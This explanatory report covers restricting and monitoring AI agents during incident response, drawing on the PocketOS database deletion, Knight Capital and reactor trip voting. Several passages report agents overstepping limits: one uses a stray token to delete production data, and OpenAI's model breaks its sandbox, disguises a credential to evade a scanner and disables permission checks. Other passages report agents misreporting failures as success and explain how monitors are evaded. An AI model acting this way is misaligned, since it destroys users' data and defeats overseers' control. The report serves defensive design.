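# Restricting capabilities and logging during incident response in AI and safety-critical software

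## Restricted states and their place in incident response

A restricted state is a mode in which an automated system keeps running but is allowed fewer actions. Operators use it when something has gone wrong, or may have, and they want to limit the system without switching it off. The idea is much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version called "Safe Mode" in its catalogue of security controls, intended for settings such as nuclear power plants, air traffic control, space operations and the military. Under the control, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CP-12 Safe Mode*, an organisation defines in advance the conditions that trigger the mode and the restrictions that then apply, and either software or a person can activate it. The control is not in any of NIST's baselines, the ready-made sets of controls from which organisations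 start, according to UpGuard's *CP-12*, a vendor's reference card.

### One agent, three responses

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The agent can read and write the customer database, send email and deploy code, and it takes 60 actions a minute. It starts editing customer records that have nothing to do with its tasks, and a few emails have gone out that nobody can account for. The engineer on duty does not know whether the cause is innocent, such as a badly worded instruction, or whether the agent is following instructions that an attacker hid in an email it read.

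She can let the agent run while she investigates. Customers notice nothing, and if the explanation is innocent, this was the right choice. But if she reads logs for ten minutes, the agent takes 600 more actions in that time. Some may be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects in time or at acceptable cost, such as sending an email or deleting a record that has no backup. The agent also keeps overwriting the records that would show what it did.

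An operator can switch the agent off, which immediately stops both new actions and the service. Tasks in progress remain unfinished, which can itself cause harm if, say, a code deployment has reached only three of five servers. Shutting down can also destroy evidence, since the agent's working context and unfinished plan may exist only in the memory of the running process.

She can instead restrict the agent. Her decision is then the trigger, the signal or decision that puts a system into the restricted state. An automatic alarm could also be the trigger. An enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each action, now lets the agent read the database but refuses writes and deployments. It holds outgoing email until a colleague releases each message. This is outside approval, which means consent to an action or a restart from someone other than the system that requests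 it. The permission to read is a lease, which ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. Every request, allowed or refused, goes into a tamper-evident log, a record in which an inspector can detect later changes or deletions. An overseer, a person or body entitled to inspect the system and to stop it, reads the log. Once the company understands what happened, it restores the agent's abilities in steps, with a check before each. This is called a staged return. If nothing was wrong, the restriction was a false trip, and its effect was to slow email for an afternoon.

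Restriction reduces risk but does not remove it. A read-only agent can still pass on what it reads if any outward channel remains open, and at its usual rate it can read a great deal. But the engineer can investigate much more safely, because she can spend an hour finding out what is going on without the agent taking 3,600 unrestricted actions in the meantime.

The case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows where this stops working. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent (the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's production database and backups with one call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some of PocketOS's customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. Accounts of the final loss differ.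 Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that a three-month-old backup survived and that staff were rebuilding the rest from payment histories and calendars, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

Nobody can restrict an agent within nine seconds of a call they haven't noticed, so only a limit already in force would have helped PocketOS. It had only a written instruction. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the text that the agent produced when its users asked for an explanation, which includes a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them. Such a text is poor evidence of why a model acted as it did. The rule, read literally, covers git, a tool for managing versions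 of code, but not storage volumes, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the model less than the systems around it. As Jacobs reports, Railway's interface let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

### Safe states, shutdown and least privilege

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives "safe state" a precise meaning in IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, although engineers often use the term interchangeably with "safe mode". The draft text, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC stands for equipment under control and safety means "freedom from unacceptable risk". A safe state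 is therefore defined by risk and a restricted state by permissions, so either can occur without the other. A car limited to 20 km/h is in a restricted state but is a hazard on a motorway, while a machine working normally at full power may well be in a safe state. A state can also be both safe and restricted. *Safe fall-back state* (2017), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary Electropedia, defines the term as a safe state that follows a safety reaction and leaves the equipment with reduced functions.

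In a note to its definition of a safe state, the IEC allows that some safe states last only while something continuously controls the equipment. Here, a safe state means a condition in which a system causes no unacceptable harm even if nobody acts further. This stricter sense is more useful for incidents because the controller may be what has failed. A restricted state counts as safe only if somebody has shown that it meets this definition. According to a further note in IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, a state that is safe for one safety function may make a hazardous event more likely for another. Holding all of the example agent's email stops fraudulent messages, but also the one telling a customer to change a stolen password.

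Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that the standard ties tolerable risk to the "current values of society" without defining whose acceptance counts. On a literal reading, he argues, German roads are safe, since people go on driving despite more than 5,000 deaths a year. The standard also limits harm to injury and damage to health, so the loss of a customer database would count only if it harmed somebody's health. For an AI agent in an office, harm has to include lost data, money and privacy, and the company has to decide for itself how much of each it will tolerate.

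A system will not necessarily enter a safe state when it fails. In 1997 IEC left "fail safe" out of the standard because it considered the concept suited to systems of fairly low complexity with well-defined failure modes. In the 2010 edition, IEC accepted the principle for designs that meet the standard's other requirements. AI agents are complex and lack well-defined failure modes, so the original reservation fits them rather well. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition adds definitions concerning artificial intelligence, but The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

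Shutdown is easier to distinguish from a restricted state. In its guidance on contingency plans, NIST lists orderly degradation, shutdown and fallback to manual operation as separate actions. It also asks organisations to consider whether a capability to disable the system automatically conflicts with their need for continuity.

Least privilege, the rule that a system should hold only the permissions its job requires, resembles a restricted state but differs in purpose and duration. Under least privilege, the company permanently removes permissions the agent never needed. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives the example of an agent that only retrieves documents and should therefore have no tools for running code. A restricted state takes away permissions that the job does need, for as long as the doubt lasts. If a restriction doesn't disrupt the company's work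 at all, the company should probably have removed the permission long before the incident.

### The stages of incident response

Incident response is the organised handling of a security failure, from the preparations before it to the repairs after it. NIST's guide used to describe a cycle of four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with six broader functions in the guide's third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. They made the change because incidents used to be rare and over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months and lessons need to be applied before it ends. The new scheme still contains the older stages, which are the easiest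 way to show where the restricted state fits.

During preparation, the company decides what the restricted state will permit, builds the enforcement point and decides who may use it. Nelson and colleagues say the incident policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the example, the engineer would then know beforehand whether she may restrict the agent on her own judgement.

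Detection begins with what NIST calls an adverse event, any event with a negative consequence. Staff declare an incident only once such events meet criteria set in advance. Before that declaration, a company can restrict an agent on suspicion, even when it would hesitate to shut down a service. Detecting a problem does not guarantee stopping it. *MI9* (2025), which proposes a system for governing AI agents while they run, reports that the system detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts in tests on 1,033 artificial scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the numbers may not carry over to real agents.

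The restricted state belongs in containment, the stage that stops harm from spreading before anyone removes its cause. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, while still letting staff choose measures by hand. They also distinguish measures by how long they should last, with emergency workarounds lasting some hours, temporary workarounds lasting up to two weeks, and solutions that are permanent. A restricted state should be an emergency or temporary workaround.

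Responders also have to choose between recovering quickly and observing the attacker for longer. Some organisations divert an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment, to watch them. Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime, and they advise consulting the legal department first. A restricted state makes this trade-off less severe, but responders still face it because an agent that is allowed to do more also reveals more. At the strictest of its four containment levels, *MI9* aims to contain the agent and still observe it by letting it continue in a controlled environment, where its tool calls return realistic answers but have no real effect.

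The next step is to remove the cause, which NIST calls eradication. In the example, the company finds the poisoned email, deletes whatever the agent stored from it and replaces any credentials that leaked. The restriction has to stay in place until this work is done. The odd behaviour may have stopped only because the agent had no permission to continue, so the engineer can't treat the change as a sign that the restriction is safe to lift. Recovery, which includes the staged return, then means checking restored parts before they go back into use, bringing services back in the right order, watching them, and using set criteria to declare the end of the incident.

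Researchers have begun to adapt these stages to AI, though they divide them differently. *AIR* (2026) builds the whole sequence into the agent's working loop. After each completed step, the system checks whether it caused an incident. If so, the agent carries out containment and recovery, and the system derives a rule that blocks similar plans in future. This seems well suited to accidental errors. It is less reassuring when an attacker steers the agent, because the agent itself carries out the containment and the check comes too late to prevent an irreversible step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with systems that have completely escaped their operators' control, divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization" and accepts that a system may survive in a contained state between the two.

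*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing a corrupted object and repairing everything derived from that object. The engineer's restriction contains the problem by blocking new edits to customer records, but it doesn't undo the earlier edits, or correct last night's sales report or any second agent that has already read them.

### Normal, restricted, stopped

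The system can be described as a small state machine, with a fixed list of states and fixed conditions for moving between them. Let *N* be the set of actions that the enforcement point allows in the normal state and *R* the set it allows in the restricted state, including those it allows only with outside approval. *R* is a proper subset of *N*. In the stopped state, the enforcement point allows no actions.

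| Move | Condition | Who may order it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal to restricted | A trigger: an alarm, or a person's suspicion | Software, or anyone on duty |
| Restricted to stopped | Harm continues despite the restriction, or the agent gets round it | Software, or an overseer |
| Normal to stopped | Serious harm is under way that a restriction would not stop | A person with that authority, or a rule set in advance |
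| Stopped to restricted | The company has removed the cause and checked the restored parts | Outside approval |
| Restricted to normal | The cause is gone, or the trigger was a false trip, and each step of the staged return passes its check | Outside approval |

The table has no move from stopped straight to normal because it is better to find out whether the repair worked while the restarted agent cannot write to the database. Software may remove abilities by itself, but only a person may restore them, since a mistaken release may cause irreversible harm, while a mistaken restriction usually disrupts some service. This argument is weaker where the service itself protects people from harm. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security that covers both employees and AI agents, follows the same pattern. Its "containments" revoke some or all of an actor's access, and only the security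 team can lift some of them, possibly after interviews with the user and the user's manager.

A restricted state works only if the agent cannot change the record of which state it is in. Otherwise, the agent could return itself to normal, and the restriction would be only advisory. Dehghantanha recommends running enforcement in independent services, so that they block violations even when an attacker controls the agent's planning. His "risk-adaptive quarantine" is similar to the restricted state described here. The operator pauses the agent's tools or switches them to a dry run, requires human approval, revokes short-lived credentials and limits network access, while keeping the session intact for investigators.

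The older practice works less well for AI agents. They can take hundreds of actions in ten minutes, which would be a respectable human response time for most office software. They also choose their own steps, so a fixed list of permissions is a weak guide to what they will do. *MI9* describes a trading agent that moves from market research to a client consultation, a risk assessment and a trade. Each step complies with the rules, but the sequence skips the independent approval that should come before the trade. An agent may also treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. At PocketOS the obstacle was a mismatch of credentials. According to the Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, which repeats other outlets' reports, the agent searched the code, found a broadly valid access token in an unrelated file and then deleted the volume.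 Agents can get around restrictions in this way without hostile intent, and they can go much further, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. It is therefore not enough for the engineer in the example to withdraw the credentials she issued. The enforcement point also has to refuse any others that the agent might find, and any that it has passed to a second agent.

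## How a system enters a restricted state

A fixed limit, an anomaly detector, a human decision or a request from the system itself can trigger the restricted state. Each trigger catches incidents that the others miss, but each can also fire when nothing is wrong (a false trip) or fail to fire during a real incident. Operators can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, so the choice of trigger depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

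### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed limit restricts the system when a measured quantity passes a preset number. The company in the earlier example could restrict its agent after 50 deleted records in an hour, or after a single attempt to delete a backup. Stock exchanges use fixed limits to halt all trading after a large enough fall in prices. A limit is fast and easy to check, and nothing the agent writes can change it. But it only covers quantities that somebody thought to count. An agent that deletes 49 records an hour never reaches the limit of 50, and an attacker who learns the number can stay below it. A limit on repeated actions can also trigger too late, since a single call caused the damage at PocketOS.

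Anthropic has two such limits in Claude Code, its coding agent, which uses a second model to block actions that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, the run ends instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the blocking model wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless calls. If those errors were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare, but a harmless session would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 calls, which would take the example agent less than an hour and a half. A limit on total blocks gets stricter the longer a session lasts, so long sessions should probably have a limit on the rate of blocks instead.

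An anomaly detector compares behaviour with a pattern of normal behaviour, so it can react to problems that nobody listed in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automated alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and odd reasoning, because many failures do not show in an agent's final output. Detectors miss harm that looks normal. The example agent edits customer records as part of its job, so its wrong edits may closely resemble its right ones. Detectors also raise false alarms when the agent does something harmless but new, such as helping with the annual accounts for the first time. Gradual change is even harder to detect, and *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists as an open question which monitors can detect drift over a session early enough for containment to help.

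*CURA* (2026) describes a read-only monitor for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The monitor's alarm threshold is set using only successful runs, so no labelled failures are needed. With the permitted false-alarm rate set at 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of failed runs, at a median of 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm in 6.6% of successful ones. These failures were tasks done wrong, which may be easier or harder to detect than attacks. The alarms were still useful, because calling in a stronger model after an alarm rescued 23 of 70 failed runs.

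A person can use information that no monitor has, such as a phone call from a puzzled customer or the knowledge that nobody should be deploying code on a Sunday. But people are slow, and they get tired. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the blocking model stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not protecting their own projects, so an engineer guarding her own database might well do better, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Still, the decline suggests that people are poor at watching a stream of routine actions. They are more useful for judging an alarm, or for acting on a suspicion when no software has raised one.

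Finally, the system can request the restriction itself. An agent may report that its instructions conflict, or that it has found a credential it did not expect, and it may have this information before any outside monitor does. But an agent can be wrong about itself. *CURA* reports that in tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success and none with a declaration of failure. Of those 64 claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. An attacker who controls the agent can also suppress the request. Operators should therefore act on such requests, but treat the lack of one as little evidence that the system is safe.

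### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders over about 45 minutes. Knight had a position limit, a monitoring screen that senior staff were looking at, and automatic error messages, but none of these stopped the software during that time. These details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), with which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

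Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the function. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server kept sending small orders without counting what it had already bought or sold.

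From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the mistaken trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have caught the error regardless of its cause.

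Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for staff on handling such an incident. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to a fault that appears just after it, but it went badly here because the team had misdiagnosed the fault and the router was live. If they had first blocked new orders from leaving the firm, the same mistake would have cost very little.

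The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control.

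### How likely an incident has to be

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but did not know what. A decision rule for that situation needs only three quantities: the probability *p* that a real incident is under way, the loss *C* from a false trip, and the net loss *L* that restriction prevents if the incident is real, which is the harm avoided minus the harm caused by the restriction itself.

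Compared with leaving the system alone, restricting it gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain is *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

If a false trip costs $50,000 and restriction would prevent a loss of $5 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%. The engineer in the example should then restrict the agent even if she thinks it 95% likely that the explanation is innocent. It would take about a hundred false trips to cost as much as one incident. Restricting the agent still feels wrong to many people, because she will usually have interrupted the service when nothing was wrong.

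*L* can be much smaller than the total damage. If an incident would cost $20 million and a read-only mode would prevent only a quarter of that, *L* is at most $5 million. *L* also shrinks over time, and at PocketOS it had fallen almost to zero within nine seconds. Suppose that halting Knight's router for the morning would have cost $5 million, which is purely a guess. With a loss of $460 million, the threshold is again about 1%, and anyone who saw the positions in the first few minutes would surely have put the probability far higher.

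The rule treats a certain loss of $50,000 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $5 million, but a company that $5 million would bankrupt should restrict sooner. The rule also leaves out the option of checking first. Checking for two minutes may be worthwhile if the agent can do little harm in that time. In some systems, *C* is large because the service itself protects people. If a false trip would do as much harm as the restriction would prevent, the threshold rises to 50%.

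Staff will rarely know *p* precisely. With a threshold of 1%, the imprecision matters less, because *p* for a serious unexplained anomaly will often be well above that. But for an automatic detector that fires many times a day, the operator can calculate *p*, and it is often surprisingly low.

### False alarms when incidents are rare

Suppose a provider runs one million agent sessions a day, of which ten are bad. Its detector catches 99% of bad sessions (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of good ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 bad sessions and flags about 1,000 good ones. Only about 1% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly.

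With the costs above, restricting every flagged session roughly breaks even when one alarm in a hundred is real. The provider would spend about $50 million a day on false trips to prevent $49.5 million in losses, so the detector would bring no net benefit. Having staff check each alarm first would be cheaper. At five minutes per alarm, this would take about ten people working full time, and 99 out of every 100 alarms would be false. Judging by the testers in Anthropic's study, those people would probably be reading less carefully by the afternoon.

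Published monitors for AI agents do much worse than this hypothetical one. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.37% on safe runs for a small model trained specifically to audit agents. Among general models on the same task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe runs and GPT-4.1 on 85.8%. The small model's developers measured all these rates on their own data. Even at 2.37%, a million sessions a day would produce about 23,700 false alarms daily.

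*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) measures a different quantity, the share of alarms that are false. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, it was between 39.4% and 57.9%. These shares are much lower than 99%, but test sets usually contain a far larger proportion of bad runs than ordinary traffic does, and the share of false alarms rises as bad runs become rarer. In the same work, false and true alarms often received similar scores, so an operator cannot count on removing the false ones by raising the alarm threshold.

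A second check helps if it uses better evidence or more careful reasoning. Anthropic's blocking model runs a quick filter first, then applies slower reasoning only to what the filter flags. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless calls, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases.

The other remedy is to make false trips cheap. Suppose the provider first responds to an alarm only by holding irreversible actions for a few minutes while the second check runs, and each hold costs $500. The threshold then falls to about 0.01%, and 1,000 false trips a day cost $500,000 instead of $50 million. Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Code is similar. A wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for another route, whereas ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical.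 On these numbers, mild restrictions based on weak evidence look much better than severe restrictions based on any evidence a detector can supply by itself.

### Two out of three

Nuclear engineers faced the same trade-off long before AI agents existed. A reactor protection system rapidly shuts the reactor down (a "scram") when a quantity such as pressure passes a limit. If the system relied on one sensor, a fault in that sensor could shut down a healthy plant or leave a dangerous one running. Designers therefore measure the same quantity through several separate channels and combine the results by voting. Under two-out-of-three voting, the system shuts the reactor down when at least two of three channels show that the quantity has passed its limit.

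Suppose that each channel errs 1% of the time, in either direction, and that the errors are independent. A false trip then needs at least two channels to be wrong at once. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%. A missed trip also needs at least two channels to be wrong, so it has the same probability. Both errors become about 34 times rarer than with one channel. The alternatives reduce one error at the expense of the other:

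| Channels needed for a trip | False trips | Missed trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| One out of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three out of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two out of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, describes two-out-of-four logic, in which a trip requires agreement between at least two of four channels. The fourth channel makes missed trips much rarer and lets technicians take one channel out for maintenance while the other three continue with two-out-of-three logic. Any one of a list of conditions is enough to cause a scram. The design therefore requires agreement between channels that measure the same thing but not between different warning signs, presumably because a real accident may produce only one of those signs.

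Requiring two of three detectors to agree prevents fewer false alarms when the detectors make the same errors. With three copies whose errors were independent, the provider with a million sessions would have about three false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and would catch 99.97% of bad sessions. If one error in ten were common to all three, about 100 false alarms a day would remain. Three copies of one language model reading the same transcript probably share far more than a tenth of their errors, and a text that an attacker finds to fool one copy will also fool the other two.

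Monitors that check different evidence, such as the agent's actions, its network traffic and its written reasoning, should make fewer of the same mistakes. But requiring them to agree may miss an incident that only one of them could have detected. A reasonable compromise is to let any single monitor trigger a restriction that causes little disruption, and to require two before imposing one that causes a lot.

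### From single actions to whole sessions

These calculations assume that somebody has decided what the detector should evaluate. Most controls on AI assistants evaluate one action at a time, but OpenAI found that this was not enough for a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes two incidents during limited internal use.

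In an evaluation on a public benchmark for training small language models, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the method in their own entries, so the disclosure could not be undone. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers and returned to the user. In effect, OpenAI had been relying on the model to trigger its own restriction, and this stopped working when the model became more persistent.

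In the other case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential, stating both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A monitor reading the whole session would have had access to this admission, whereas the scanner checked only a single action that looked harmless.

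A model can also get past a check on single actions by trying repeatedly. If the check stops 99% of attempts and the attempts vary enough to be independent, a model that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Someone who looks at the whole session sees 99 blocked attempts, which are far stronger evidence than any one of them.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks sessions as they develop for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions.

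OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot apply the calculations above to the monitor. The model may also misbehave differently on each replay, which makes a good result on a small set harder to interpret.

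In one of the three misses, the model unnecessarily started a second agent session with the permission checks switched off. In another, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. The label "low severity" seems too mild for the last two. The harm was small partly because the attempts failed, and a trigger should respond to an attempt whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI still restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious, and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less.

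### Who may stop a system

In OpenAI's arrangement, software can pause a session and the user can resume it. Letting software pause the session is sound for the reasons already given, but letting the user resume it is a weaker safeguard, because the user wants the task finished and is the person most likely to accept an innocent explanation for whatever triggered the pause.

Restricting a system should take less authority than stopping it, because a mistaken stop usually costs more. If a full stop costs $500,000 when nothing is wrong and prevents the same $5 million, the threshold for stopping is about 9%, compared with 1% for restricting. Anyone on duty may therefore restrict the example agent, but a full stop needs someone with special authority, who has to be within reach on every shift. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a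 malfunctioning system from the market, and a company can write such guidance in an afternoon.

An engineer who expects a reprimand for every false trip will wait longer to restrict the system than the company would want, because *C* does not include the reprimand. Managers can fix this by treating a reasonable false trip as part of the job. If anyone on staff can restrict the system, an attacker with a stolen staff account could do so to disrupt the service. That risk seems acceptable as long as the restriction is mild and easy to reverse, and the log records who ordered it.

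Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its assigned overseers intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state, which takes more than cutting the power. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

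The article applies its requirements "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not set a probability or level of harm at which anyone must stop the system. It also does not require a restricted state between normal operation and a halt, although the power to "intervene" allows for one.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act will cover systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group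 of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The agent in the example, which handles a customer database and email, probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so its company will have to decide for itself who may stop it.

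## Blocking irreversible actions

When a trigger fires, reversibility is a more useful criterion for deciding which actions to refuse than whether an action belongs to the attack or the fault, because engineers can apply it before they know the cause. It also leaves some actions available, whereas refusing everything would be no different from a shutdown. Blocking irreversible actions prevents losses that even a good investigation couldn't repair, and the company can undo other mistakes, though this takes some time.

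### Sorting actions by reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. For each action, the company has to ask who, if anyone, can restore the earlier state, how long it takes and what it costs. It also has to ask whether anyone outside the company has already seen the result or relied on it, because correcting a record does not undo what a customer did after reading it. The table lists the answers for the example agent, assuming it can also make payments and grant access. The times are rough guesses for a small company that makes daily backups.

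| Action | Who can undo it, and how fast | What undoing leaves behind | In the restricted state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a record | Nobody can undo a disclosure | Whatever the agent has passed on | Allowed, for the records it needs |
| Draft an email | Anyone, in seconds | Nothing | Allowed |
| Write (edit a record) | Staff, in minutes, if the database keeps old values | Decisions that people based on the wrong value | Refused |
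| Delete a record | An administrator, in hours, while a backup exists | A gap where changes since the backup used to be | Refused |
| Send an email | Nobody | A recipient who may have acted on it | Held for a colleague |
| Pay a bill | The bank or the recipient, in days, if they agree | Fees, and any money the recipient has spent | Refused |
| Deploy code | An engineer, in minutes | Data that the new code changed | Refused |
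| Grant access | An administrator, in seconds | Whatever the new user copied or changed | Refused |

Reversing an action quickly may not undo its effects. An administrator can revoke a new user's access in seconds, but if the user has already downloaded the customer list, the company has permanently lost control of it.

Reading can also cause harm that can't be undone. *AIR*, which describes an incident-response system for agents, counts reading sensitive files among the incidents that no later step can remedy. Microsoft describes a mild example involving Azure SRE Agent, its agent for diagnosing faults in cloud systems. The agent found a customer's secret credential in a code repository, included it in its report, and stored another copy in its memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The reminder could not undo the exposure, and the credential was now in two new places that nobody would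 think to check when replacing it. A company can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical history. The engineer should therefore let the restricted agent read only the records it needs for the work it is still allowed to do.

### When a deletion can be undone

Until the end of April 2026, a customer of the cloud provider Railway who deleted a storage volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same deletion through Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. On 13 April a customer lost a database this way and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Eleven days later, PocketOS's coding agent used the same API call to delete a volume.

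Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* a little over 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, but the volume it deleted held the production data. Railway could not yet tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published after Railway had recovered the database. Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Reports of PocketOS's final loss probably conflict because they were written on different days.

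It matters who can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Railway could undo the deletion when PocketOS could not, but the recovery came too late for the car rental firms that needed their bookings on Saturday morning. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described a similar timing problem. The producers could presumably edit the season again from the original footage, but not before the broadcast date.

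A backup helps only if the deletion doesn't reach it, and PocketOS's own backups were deleted with the volume. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a larger case, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion, including the copies in other regions. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. Even a provider that keeps careful copies depends on another company's controls. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took Railway offline.

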